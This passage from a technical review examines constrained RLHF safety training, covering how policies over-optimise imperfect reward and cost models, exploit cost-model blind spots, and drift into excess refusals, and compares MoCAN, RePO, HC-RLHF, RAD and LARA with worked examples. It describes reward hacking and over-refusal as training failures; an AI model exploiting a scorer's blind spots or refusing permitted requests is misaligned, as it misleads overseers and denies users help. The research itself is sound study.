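But the students misranked between 47% and 56% of the 5,000 test pairs, about the same as guessing. They may have learned little about harm, or the probability a model gives to existing text may be a poor guide to what it learned. The 45.7% is also hard to reconcile with the supplement, which gives a standard deviation of 0.117 for that student's confidences. The published counts of confident errors would require one above 0.16. And with only one pair of models, the experiment can't show whether a wider gap between models makes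 matters worse.

Osooli and colleagues give a useful bound on a student's error. The student's error is at most the teacher's error plus the difference between their scores, all measured as root mean squares over responses from the teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.2 and the student differs from it by 0.1, the student's error is at most 0.3. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 0.1, so the student's error could be anywhere from half the teacher's to one and a half times it.

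A developer therefore can't tell what the student has inherited from the weak model by measuring how often the two agree. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a more general result, that a weak supervisor's value to a particular student can't be identified from agreement alone. If the policy's own harm judgments differed from the cost model's, the developer would still need correct labels to know which was right.

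### What policy size did to an imperfect reward

To get around the shortage of correct labels, Gao and colleagues treated a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then trained policies against a proxy and used the gold model to score the policies' responses.

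The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta_g\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here α and β_g are fitted constants, and β_g is unrelated to the KL coefficient β. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β_g − 1), where it equals β_g·d. As the proxy reward model grew, α stayed nearly constant and β_g fell, so a larger model lets training continue for longer and reach a higher gold score. With α at 1, for example, lowering β_g from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the best gold score from 1.36 to 1.79.

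A larger policy made much less difference. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy, so the policies were 100 and 500 times its size. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

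The team had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. One explanation they offer is that this kind of training reweights responses according to how likely they were at the start. A larger policy imitates human demonstrations better, but that doesn't necessarily make it more likely to produce the responses that the proxy overrates.

This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding. Gao's gap is an average over all responses, while the deception score is a proportion of new mistakes. The average loss could stay the same while more of it came from cases the weaker model can't judge.

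There are other reasons not to rely on the result for harm budgets. It comes from GPT-3 policies of two sizes, trained with a reward that covered general instructions and had no separate harm score. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that could. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still calls their study the closest empirical forerunner of its work, but notes that they found no explicit law for the amount of training data.

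Their formula also predicts the benefit of retraining the reward model partway through. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β_g·d·log k. In the first numerical example, three stages would raise it from 1.36 to about 2.85. This supports the Beaver team's decision to retrain in three rounds. However, the formula assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and the Beaver cost models became less accurate at classifying safety after the first round.

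Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, investigated why the proxy stops working. They collected the responses a policy wrote during training and separated those in which every token was plausible in its position, given the proxy's training data, from the rest. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between plausible responses but only 58.1% of the others, which is not far above chance. Responses with implausible tokens became more common as training went on.

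### Using multipliers to stop at a proxy's limit

If a score stops tracking quality beyond some point, training could stop increasing it there. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses multipliers to do this. It uses the term *proxy point* for the value beyond which raising the score lowers true quality.

One study trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how similar the reply was to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. An average of other text-quality measures stood in for human judgment. When the policy maximised either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. The reward value at which it peaked is called the proxy point. The best combination of the two rewards differed from their separate proxy points because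 the rewards were correlated, so raising one also changed the other.

In one version of their method, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while each reward has to equal its target θ_i:

$$\min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r_i]=\theta_i\;\text{ for each } i$$

Each reward has its own multiplier, which rises while the average reward is below the target and falls when it is above. The multiplier can become negative, which penalises further increases in that reward. Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation scores with this approach than with fixed reward weights.

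A harm budget already does something similar, since λ falls once the average estimated cost is below the budget. For this purpose, a developer would set the budget at the point where lowering the estimated cost further no longer means less harm. A budget stricter than that might increase refusals without making the policy safer.

But finding that level requires measuring true harm. Moskovitz and colleagues either trained several times and fitted a surface to the results, or checked the true quality repeatedly during a single run. Both would be expensive with people judging harm. The level would also depend on the reward model, just as each proxy point depended on the other reward, and probably on the policy.

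A limit on an average also can't prevent harmful answers from moving into a blind spot, as the worked example showed. Dai, Chen and colleagues also object that such limits don't account for where the reward model is reliable. Training may then stay close to the original model and miss better responses that the reward model could have scored correctly.

### Why some reversal almost always exists

Retraining and stopping early both leave some errors in the cost model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that it is essentially impossible for all of a model's errors to be harmless when the set of available policies is large. Errors are harmless here if the model misses some differences between policies but never ranks the more harmful of two as less harmful. The paper is mainly about models that predict how an environment will change, but its theorem also covers errors in rewards,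 and a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

The theorem compares two ways of valuing policies. They have a *reversal* if one ranks policy P strictly above policy Q and the other ranks Q strictly above P. A reversal must exist under three conditions:

- Neither way of valuing policies gives every policy the same value.
- The two don't put all policies in the same order, including ties.
- The set of policies contains an *open subset*, which means that around some policy, every sufficiently small change to its probabilities is also available.

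The drain-cleaner example shows why the third condition matters. Suppose the cost model correctly scores one harmful answer as 1 but scores an equally harmful one as 0.

| Policy | True harm | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives the detected harmful answer | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the undetected harmful answer | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the detected answer 4% of the time, otherwise refuses | 0.04 | 0.04 |
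| Gives the undetected answer 90% of the time, otherwise refuses | 0.90 | 0 |

Among the first three policies, the two columns differ only in ties, so there is no reversal. A pair of rewards like this is possible when there are finitely many policies, but a reversal appears once mixtures are available. The fourth policy is much safer than the fifth, but the cost model rates the fifth as safer. Both meet a budget of 0.05, so the budget doesn't remove the problem. If any policies are strictly within a budget, they form an open set, and the theorem applies to them as well.

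The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, which fits text of limited length. The third condition is less realistic for language models, because their weights are shared and the set of policies they can represent may contain no open subset. The lack of an open subset could rule out some reversals, but a model that can represent both of the last two policies already has a reversal.

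The theorem also doesn't give the size of a reversal. If the estimated cost of every response is within e of its true harm, then any policy's average estimated cost is within e of its average true harm. So when the two averages rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, the gaps between the policies can't exceed e on both scales. A cost model with small errors everywhere can't cause a large reversal, but one with a blind spot has an e near 1, even if the answers it misjudges are extremely rare.

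The theorem also doesn't predict that training will find the worse policy. In the worked example, whether it did depended on the KL coefficient β and on the blind-spot answer's reward and initial probability. If a more capable policy started with a probability of 1 in 100 for that answer instead of 1 in 1,000, the answer would become more likely than the careful one once β fell below 0.29, instead of 0.17. In this case, greater ability would increase the danger by making the policy more likely to produce answers whose harm the cost model can't detect. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect for general instructions, but they didn't test for it with harmful answers that require expertise.

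## Constraints designed to tolerate a wrong estimate

If a cost model will always make some errors, a developer can look for a constraint that those errors affect less. The usual constraint compares the policy's average estimated cost with a fixed budget. Researchers have proposed at least four replacements:

- MoCAN requires the policy to score better than the reference model by a set margin.
- RePO penalises each response that scores above zero, however low the average is.
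- HC-RLHF adds a safety allowance to the average, then tests the trained policy before accepting it.
- RAD compares the whole distribution of estimated costs with the reference model's.

These constraints all still rely on the cost model to identify harm, so none can detect a harmful answer that the cost model scores as safe. They differ in how much damage each kind of error can do.

### A margin over the reference model

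MoCAN (Model-based Constrained Alignment via dualization) comes from Huang and colleagues, who calculate λ before training. Written in terms of cost, their constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat c] \;\ge\; b$$

where b is the margin. Suppose the cost model adds an error f(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response, such as two extra points for anything about murder. The policy and the reference model answer the same prompts, so the error raises both averages equally:

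$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c^*]+\mathbb{E}[f]\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c^*]+\mathbb{E}[f]\big)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c^*]$$

Under a fixed budget, such an error still changes λ, though it cancels when training compares responses to the same prompt. Under a margin constraint, it has no effect. If a misplaced zero caused the false alarms in Pandit and colleagues' audit, a margin constraint would have removed their effect.

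A margin doesn't set the final level of harm, though. If 60% of the reference model's answers are harmful and the policy improves by 20 percentage points, 40% of its answers are still harmful.

Errors on particular responses only partly cancel. In the drain-cleaner example, a third of the reference model's answers are harmful, so with correct scores a margin of 0.283 is equivalent to the budget of 0.05. If the cost model wrongly scores the careful answer 0.2, the reference model's estimated average rises from 0.333 to 0.4, because it gives careful answers too. The limit on the policy's average then rises to 0.117. With β at 1, the policy refuses 50% of the time, compared with 75% under the fixed budget and 26% with correct scores, so the margin removes about half of the extra refusals.

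When the cost model underestimates the harm of a common answer, the margin becomes stricter, while a fixed budget becomes looser. If the model scores the harmful answer 0.9 instead of 1, removing that answer produces less measured improvement, so the policy has to reduce harmful answers to 1.9% instead of 5% to reach the same margin. If the score is below 0.85, no policy can reach the margin. λ then rises to its cap, which risks mass refusal just as an unreachable budget does.

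### What the stability theorem covers

Huang and colleagues define a cost model's accuracy using pairs of responses. They draw a prompt and two responses from the reference model, then compare the estimated difference in cost with the true difference. The cost model is accurate to within ε if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_0\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\big(\hat c(x,y_1)-\hat c(x,y_0)-c^*(x,y_1)+c^*(x,y_0)\big)^2\Big]\le\varepsilon^2$$

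This has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, which allows for an unlucky set of training labels. A shift that depends only on the prompt doesn't count as an error here. The reward model's accuracy, ε_r, is defined the same way.

Under their stability theorem (Theorem 3), the true reduction in harm from a policy trained with such models falls short of the margin by at most a multiple of ε. The policy's true objective, reward minus the KL penalty, is within a multiple of ε_r of the best possible.

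The theorem's guarantee about reward holds only if the ideal policy, the one that would be best under the true scores, also meets the margin under the estimated scores. The false alarm on the careful answer breaks this condition, because the ideal policy's estimated improvement is only 0.21 instead of 0.283. The theorem therefore doesn't bound how much helpfulness can be lost to this kind of false alarm.

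For harm, the detailed version of the theorem gives the multiple:

$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{1+\sqrt{M}}{\sqrt2},\qquad M=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

M measures *coverage*, or how well the reference model's responses represent the policy's. It equals 1 when the two models are identical, and it grows when the policy often gives responses that the reference model rarely gives.

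The blind-spot version of the drain example shows why coverage matters. The cost model misjudges only one reference response in 1,000, so ε is 0.045, which looks excellent. ε stays the same at every β, but M doesn't:

| β | Blind-spot answers | M | Shortfall the theorem allows | Actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.7 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 13% | 19 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.125 | 85% | 730 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

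M rises as β falls because the policy gives the rare answer more often. In the last row, the actual shortfall is nearly as large as the theorem's bound, so a tighter proof would not have improved the bound much.

For a language model, M can be far larger than in this example. It is always at least e raised to the KL divergence, so at a divergence of 10 the multiple of ε is over 100, and a cost model with an ε of 0.01 could miss the margin by a full point. A developer could detect poor coverage from the policy's own responses. In the last row, most of them are hundreds of times more likely than under the reference model.

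More labels can reduce ε. Huang and colleagues cite a result in which ε² is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons if annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. A cost model that is too small will still make some errors.

### Predicting the safety score before training

To calculate λ, Huang and colleagues sampled the Alpaca model that the Beaver team had started from, drawing 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They scored these responses with the first Beaver reward and cost models. They could then reweight the responses for any λ and predict the average cost of the resulting policy without training it.

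They trained a policy for each of eight margins, from −1.4 to 5.4 points of cost. They used artificial comparisons, picking the winner of each pair at random with odds that depended on r − λĉ. The measured improvements were close to the predictions, and the policies nearly met their margins.

This experiment treated the Beaver cost model's scores as the true cost. It used them to calculate λ, to help label the training pairs and to measure the result. The agreement shows that the calculation works and that training can come close to the ideal policy. The experiment doesn't test the stability theorem, because the estimated cost and the "true" cost were the same number.

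With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the calculated λ was too high for large margins. A developer who saved too few responses would therefore penalise harm more than the margin requires, which could add refusals even with a perfect cost model. Adding prompts helped less than adding responses, and λ had mostly stabilised by about 600 prompts.

Huang and colleagues also tested PECAN, a variant without a separate cost model. It trains a model on safety comparisons and scores a response's safety by how much this training changes the response's probability. GPT-4 Turbo, which was not used in training, compared answers from PECAN and MoCAN policies with Alpaca's, and PECAN had a slightly worse trade-off between helpfulness and safety than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to inaccurate scores. The result is some evidence that a poorer estimate of harm worsens the trade-off,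 although the two methods also differ in other ways.

### Penalising each violating response

RePO (Rectified Policy Optimization), the method in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, aims to stop very safe responses from making up for harmful ones. In its example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5. Their average is −2.5, so they meet a budget of zero. RePO replaces each cost with max(0, ĉ) before averaging. The difference is clearest when one of the two responses changes:

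| Change | Average cost | Average after replacing negative costs with zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| The harmful response goes from 5 to 0 | −5 | 0 |
| The safe response goes from −10 to −15 | −5 | 2.5 |

An ordinary budget credits both improvements equally, though only the first removes harm. A policy can achieve the second by turning an acceptable answer into a more emphatic refusal.

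Ignoring cost differences below zero could therefore reduce over-refusal. Suppose a careful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, while a refusal has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of −6. At λ = 1, the ordinary net scores are 4 for the answer and 6.5 for the refusal, so the refusal scores higher even though the cost model correctly classifies both as safe. RePO compares only the rewards, so the answer scores higher, 3 to 0.5.

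The advantage disappears if a false alarm takes the answer's score above zero. At a cost of 2, the answer's net score under RePO is 3 − 2λ, and the refusal overtakes it once λ exceeds 1.25. RePO is then likely to keep favouring the refusal, because its λ never falls:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \min\big(\lambda_{\max},\; \lambda+\text{step}\times\text{average of}\max(0,\hat c)\big)$$

If the policy gives only safe answers but the cost model scores one in 20 of them at +2, each update adds 0.1 times the step size to λ, and nothing lowers it. Under an ordinary budget, the negative scores of the other 19 answers would probably keep λ down.

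At any finite λ, the ideal policy gives some probability to everything the reference model might write, so it also can't meet the requirement that every response score zero or below. In a long enough run, λ will reach its cap, which then acts as a fixed weight, much like the one in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. In the drain example with a cap of 20, the policy refuses 27% of the time with correct scores and 95% of the time with the false alarm of 0.2.

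Under RePO, a harmful response that the cost model fails to flag no longer gets a bonus or offsets harm in other responses, but it still gets its full reward. RePO also divides the net score of flagged responses only by 1 + λ, which reduces the weight on their reward.

To test the method, the team first took a policy whose average cost was already within budget although the cost model flagged nearly half of its responses. Training with the ordinary constraint left the number of flagged responses high, while RePO reduced it. For Alpaca, the team then compared RePO with the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released. For a smaller Llama model, it ran Safe RLHF itself:

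| Starting model | Training | Average estimated cost | Safe according to Beaver's cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

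The second row shows the offsetting in a real model. Its average cost of −12.50 would easily meet any of the Beaver budgets, yet the cost model still flags more than 9% of its responses.

RePO was trained against this cost model, so GPT-4's verdicts are better evidence. They show RePO gaining about 21 points over Safe RLHF for Alpaca and 23 for Llama. We can't treat the gap between the last two columns as the cost model's miss rate, because GPT-4 judged a different mix of prompts. The gap was already about 20 points before any training.

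The Beaver reward model scored RePO's answers as more helpful than the starting model's. With Alpaca as the starting model, RePO's answers scored 1.01 points higher, while Safe RLHF's scored 0.71 points lower. We would expect this if RePO had stopped pushing safe answers towards refusal. But the main comparisons don't include how often each model refused safe requests, so other explanations are possible.

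### A pessimistic bound and a safety test

An average over a limited number of responses can be low by luck. HC-RLHF (High-Confidence RLHF), from Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guards against this twice. During training, the policy has to meet a stricter constraint:

$$\text{mean}(\hat c)+K\,\text{sd}(\hat c)\;\le\; d$$

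The standard deviation, sd, measures how widely the estimated costs vary. K depends on δ, the accepted probability of failure, and on the sample sizes:

$$K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt n}$$

B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the number set aside for the final test, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for large samples when δ is 0.1. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 by experiment. These multipliers make the bound wider than a single check would need, because training checks the constraint repeatedly and one check may pass by chance. With B at 128 and n at 4,000, K is about 0.5, so if the costs have a standard deviation of 5, their average has to be about 2.5 points below the budget.

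After training, the policy answers the prompts that the developer set aside. It passes if

$$\text{mean}(\hat c)+\frac{\text{sd}(\hat c)}{\sqrt n}\,t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\;\le\; d$$

With a standard deviation of 5, the average cost has to be at least 0.10 below the budget for the policy to pass if the test uses 4,000 responses, and at least 0.65 below if it uses 100. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the earlier model.

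Under the accompanying theorem, the probability of accepting a policy that exceeds the budget is at most δ. The theorem assumes independent test responses, an approximately normal sample average, and the same mix of prompts in testing and in use. If users find new ways to phrase dangerous requests after release, the guarantee no longer applies.

The budget in this theorem applies to the estimated cost. In the proof, each measurement of safety is the cost model's score for a response, so the test covers *sampling error* (the difference between the average of a sample and the average over all the responses the policy might give) but not the difference between the estimated cost and the true harm. In the drain example with the miss, the cost model scores the harmful answer 0.2, so a policy that gives this answer 24% of the time has an average estimated cost of 0.048. With 4,000 test responses,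 the upper bound is just under the budget of 0.05, so the policy passes, although its true harm is nearly five times the budget.

The same test could cover both kinds of error if people labelled the test responses. If 8 of 400 responses were harmful (2%), the upper bound would be about 3%, and the policy would pass with a budget of 5%. The policy with 24% harmful answers would almost certainly fail. The labels would also reveal a blind spot that had spread, because they describe the trained policy's responses rather than the reference model's. Han needed a similar number of labels to correct a scorer's average level, and a few hundred labels cost much less than a new round of annotation for training.

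Another difficulty is that zero on the cost scale may not separate safe responses from unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on rankings of harm, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used to set zero as the border. In the Beaver ablation, a cost model trained this way classified safety correctly only 55.4% of the time. Certifying that the average score is below zero therefore does not certify that the average response is safe.

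When the scores are correct, the pessimistic constraint adds few refusals. In the drain example with K at 0.5, it reduces harmful answers from 5% to 0.7% and raises refusals from 26% to 27%. With the false alarm of 0.2, however, careful answers raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so they can make up at most 10% of the responses, down from 25% under the ordinary constraint. Refusals rise from 75% to about 90%. A miss on the harmful answer does less damage than under the ordinary constraint, because harmful answers also fall from 25% to at most 10%.

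The standard deviation rises when a response scores far below the average as well as far above it, so training gains less from making very safe responses even safer. With K at 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5, the gain disappears for a response 10 points below the average. Like RePO's rectification, this weakens one incentive to replace ordinary safe answers with emphatic refusals.

Chittepu and colleagues tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They repeated the experiment 30 times with the smallest model, a δ of 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts, and no accepted policy exceeded the budget on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate is probably below 10%, consistent with the theorem's guarantee. But every trained policy passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject a policy that exceeds the budget.

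One Llama policy was trained with each method at each of five budgets. According to the cost model's scores, the Safe RLHF policies met budgets of 0, −4 and −7 but not −9 or −12, while the HC-RLHF policies met all five.

GPT-4o mini, used as an outside judge, also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. For Llama, it rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, with ties in the rest. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. The helpfulness ratings make it unlikely that the stricter constraint reduced harm by adding curt refusals, although the comparison did not separately test harmless requests that sound dangerous.

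### Comparing whole distributions

Two policies with the same average cost can differ greatly in their worst responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares the policy with the reference model at every level of cost.

The comparison relies on *first-order stochastic dominance*. A policy's costs are lower in this sense if, for every threshold, its probability of exceeding that threshold is no greater than the reference model's. With equal numbers of responses, we can check this by sorting the costs and comparing them rank by rank:

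| Model | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Policy A | −6 | −2 | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Policy B | −12 | −8 | 0 | 8 | −3 |

Policy A has a lower harm cost than the reference model at every rank, so it satisfies the condition. Policy B has a much lower average cost but fails because its worst response is worse than the reference model's.

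Training uses a looser version of this condition. Let Q(q) be the cost below which a share q of a model's responses fall. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(0,\;Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

The formula adds up the improvements and ignores any ranks that got worse. For policy A the improvements are 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5. For policy B they are 8, 8, 2 and 0, an average of 4.5. With κ at 4, only policy B meets the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't certify dominance, but say the ignored part usually approaches zero by the end of training.

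In this form, RAD's constraint is never stricter than requiring the average to improve by κ, so very safe responses can still offset harmful ones. Any policy that improves its average by κ satisfies the constraint, because the average improvement equals the sum in the formula minus whatever got worse.

Weighting the ranks solves this problem. One such weighting, *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), counts only the 10% of responses with the highest cost. If we count only the highest rank in the table, policy A improves by 1 and policy B does not improve. A refusal then gets no credit for scoring −12 instead of −4.

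But the cost model's estimates also determine which responses fall in the weighted tail. Harmful answers in its blind spots get low estimates and never enter the tail, while safe answers it wrongly flags do. With the error rates assumed earlier for Beaver-v3, only about one flagged response in eight would be harmful, so focusing on the tail would mostly push the policy away from safe answers.

In RAD, as in MoCAN, an error that raises every cost score by the same amount cancels out. An error that differs between prompts may not, because RAD pools the scores from all prompts before sorting them. Suppose the reference model's responses to two prompts have costs of 0 and 4, and the policy lowers the second cost to 1 without changing the first. If we compare only each model's higher cost, the improvement is 3. But if the cost model adds 10 to every response to the first prompt, the higher cost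 is 10 for both models, and the measured improvement is zero.

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights and three random seeds each. They set κ at 10 and gave Safe RLHF a budget of −10, because the reference model's average cost was close to zero. According to the cost model, 93% of Safe RLHF's responses were safe, compared with 55% for the starting model. For the RAD versions the figure ranged from 88% to 97%:

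| Weights on the ranks | Safe according to the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% / 22.2% / 39.8% |
| A single high rank | 88% | 39.6% / 28.6% / 31.8% |
| Top 10% (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% / 46.5% / 24.9% |
| Rising, linear | 94% | 34.2% / 37.0% / 28.9% |
| Rising, power | 96% | 30.4% / 48.9% / 20.7% |
| Rising, exponential | 96% | 28.0% / 52.2% / 19.9% |
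| Rising, Wang | 96% | 24.7% / 49.7% / 25.5% |

The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, as expected from such a loose constraint. CVaR did best according to the cost model, but it scored about the same as Safe RLHF on HarmBench, where GPT-4o mini judged the responses. The power and exponential versions had clearer leads over Safe RLHF, of about 10 and 8 points. The methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms, so the constraint may not explain all of the difference.

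The reward model rated Safe RLHF's answers higher than those of three RAD versions: CVaR, the single high rank and the linear weights. Chittepu and colleagues describe the lower reward as a tradeoff for greater caution. They don't report how much of the difference came from refusals.

### Changing λ after finding an error

With all of these methods, correcting the cost model means retraining the policy, as the Beaver team did between rounds. Chittepu and colleagues' inference-time method, LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), described earlier for its calculation of λ, avoids this by leaving the language model unchanged. In LARA's simplest form, the model writes several responses to each prompt and a program returns the one with the highest r − λĉ.

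If an audit finds that the cost model scores careful answers about drains as more harmful than they are, the developer can correct those scores, rescore a small set of saved responses and search for a new λ. The corrected scores and new λ apply from the next request. Each request takes more compute, because the system has to generate and score several responses.

Choosing among N responses also limits the damage from a rare miss, because no response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the reference model. If the reference model gives the blind-spot answer once in 1,000 times, choosing among 20 responses can raise its frequency to at most 2%, whatever its reward. Training with a weak KL penalty raised it to 85%. The same limit applies to good answers that the reference model seldom gives, which is one reason selection may improve a model less than training does.

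In tests with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, the calculated λ was close to the smallest value that met the budget, and higher values reduced helpfulness. But when GPT-4o mini rated Llama's selected responses, helpfulness and harmlessness changed little across λ values of 0, the calculated 0.6 and a maximum of 2.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, GPT-4o mini. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models also used for evaluation, so the model may have been rating overall quality. Alternatively, lowering the estimated cost may have done little to reduce harm. Human labels on the same responses could distinguish these explanations. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off according to both kinds of judge, so the method that was easy to correct performed somewhat worse.

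### Which errors each constraint removes

The main evaluations of the four training methods don't count refusals of safe requests, so the last column uses the drain example where possible, with a false alarm of 0.2 on the careful answer. In that case, an ordinary budget leads to 75% refusals, compared with 26% when the scores are correct.

| Method | Shift that depends only on the prompt | False alarm | Miss | Sampling noise | Price in refusals |
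|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | Cancels | Partly cancels if the reference model gives the same answers | Tightens the constraint if common; remains if rare | Remains; too few responses per prompt can make λ too high | 50% with the false alarm |
| RePO | Remains, and can move safe answers above zero | Remains, and λ never falls | No penalty, but no bonus or offsetting either | Remains; an unlucky batch raises λ permanently | 95% with the false alarm and a cap of 20; fewer refusals where safe answers score below zero |
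| HC-RLHF | Remains | Remains, and raises both the mean and the standard deviation | Remains, though the stricter bound reduces its effect | Covered, under the theorem's assumptions | About 90% with the false alarm and K at 0.5; 27% with correct scores |
| RAD | Cancels if it is the same for every prompt | Remains; weights on the tail increase its effect | Remains, and stays out of the weighted tail | Remains | Unknown; three of seven versions were less helpful than Safe RLHF |
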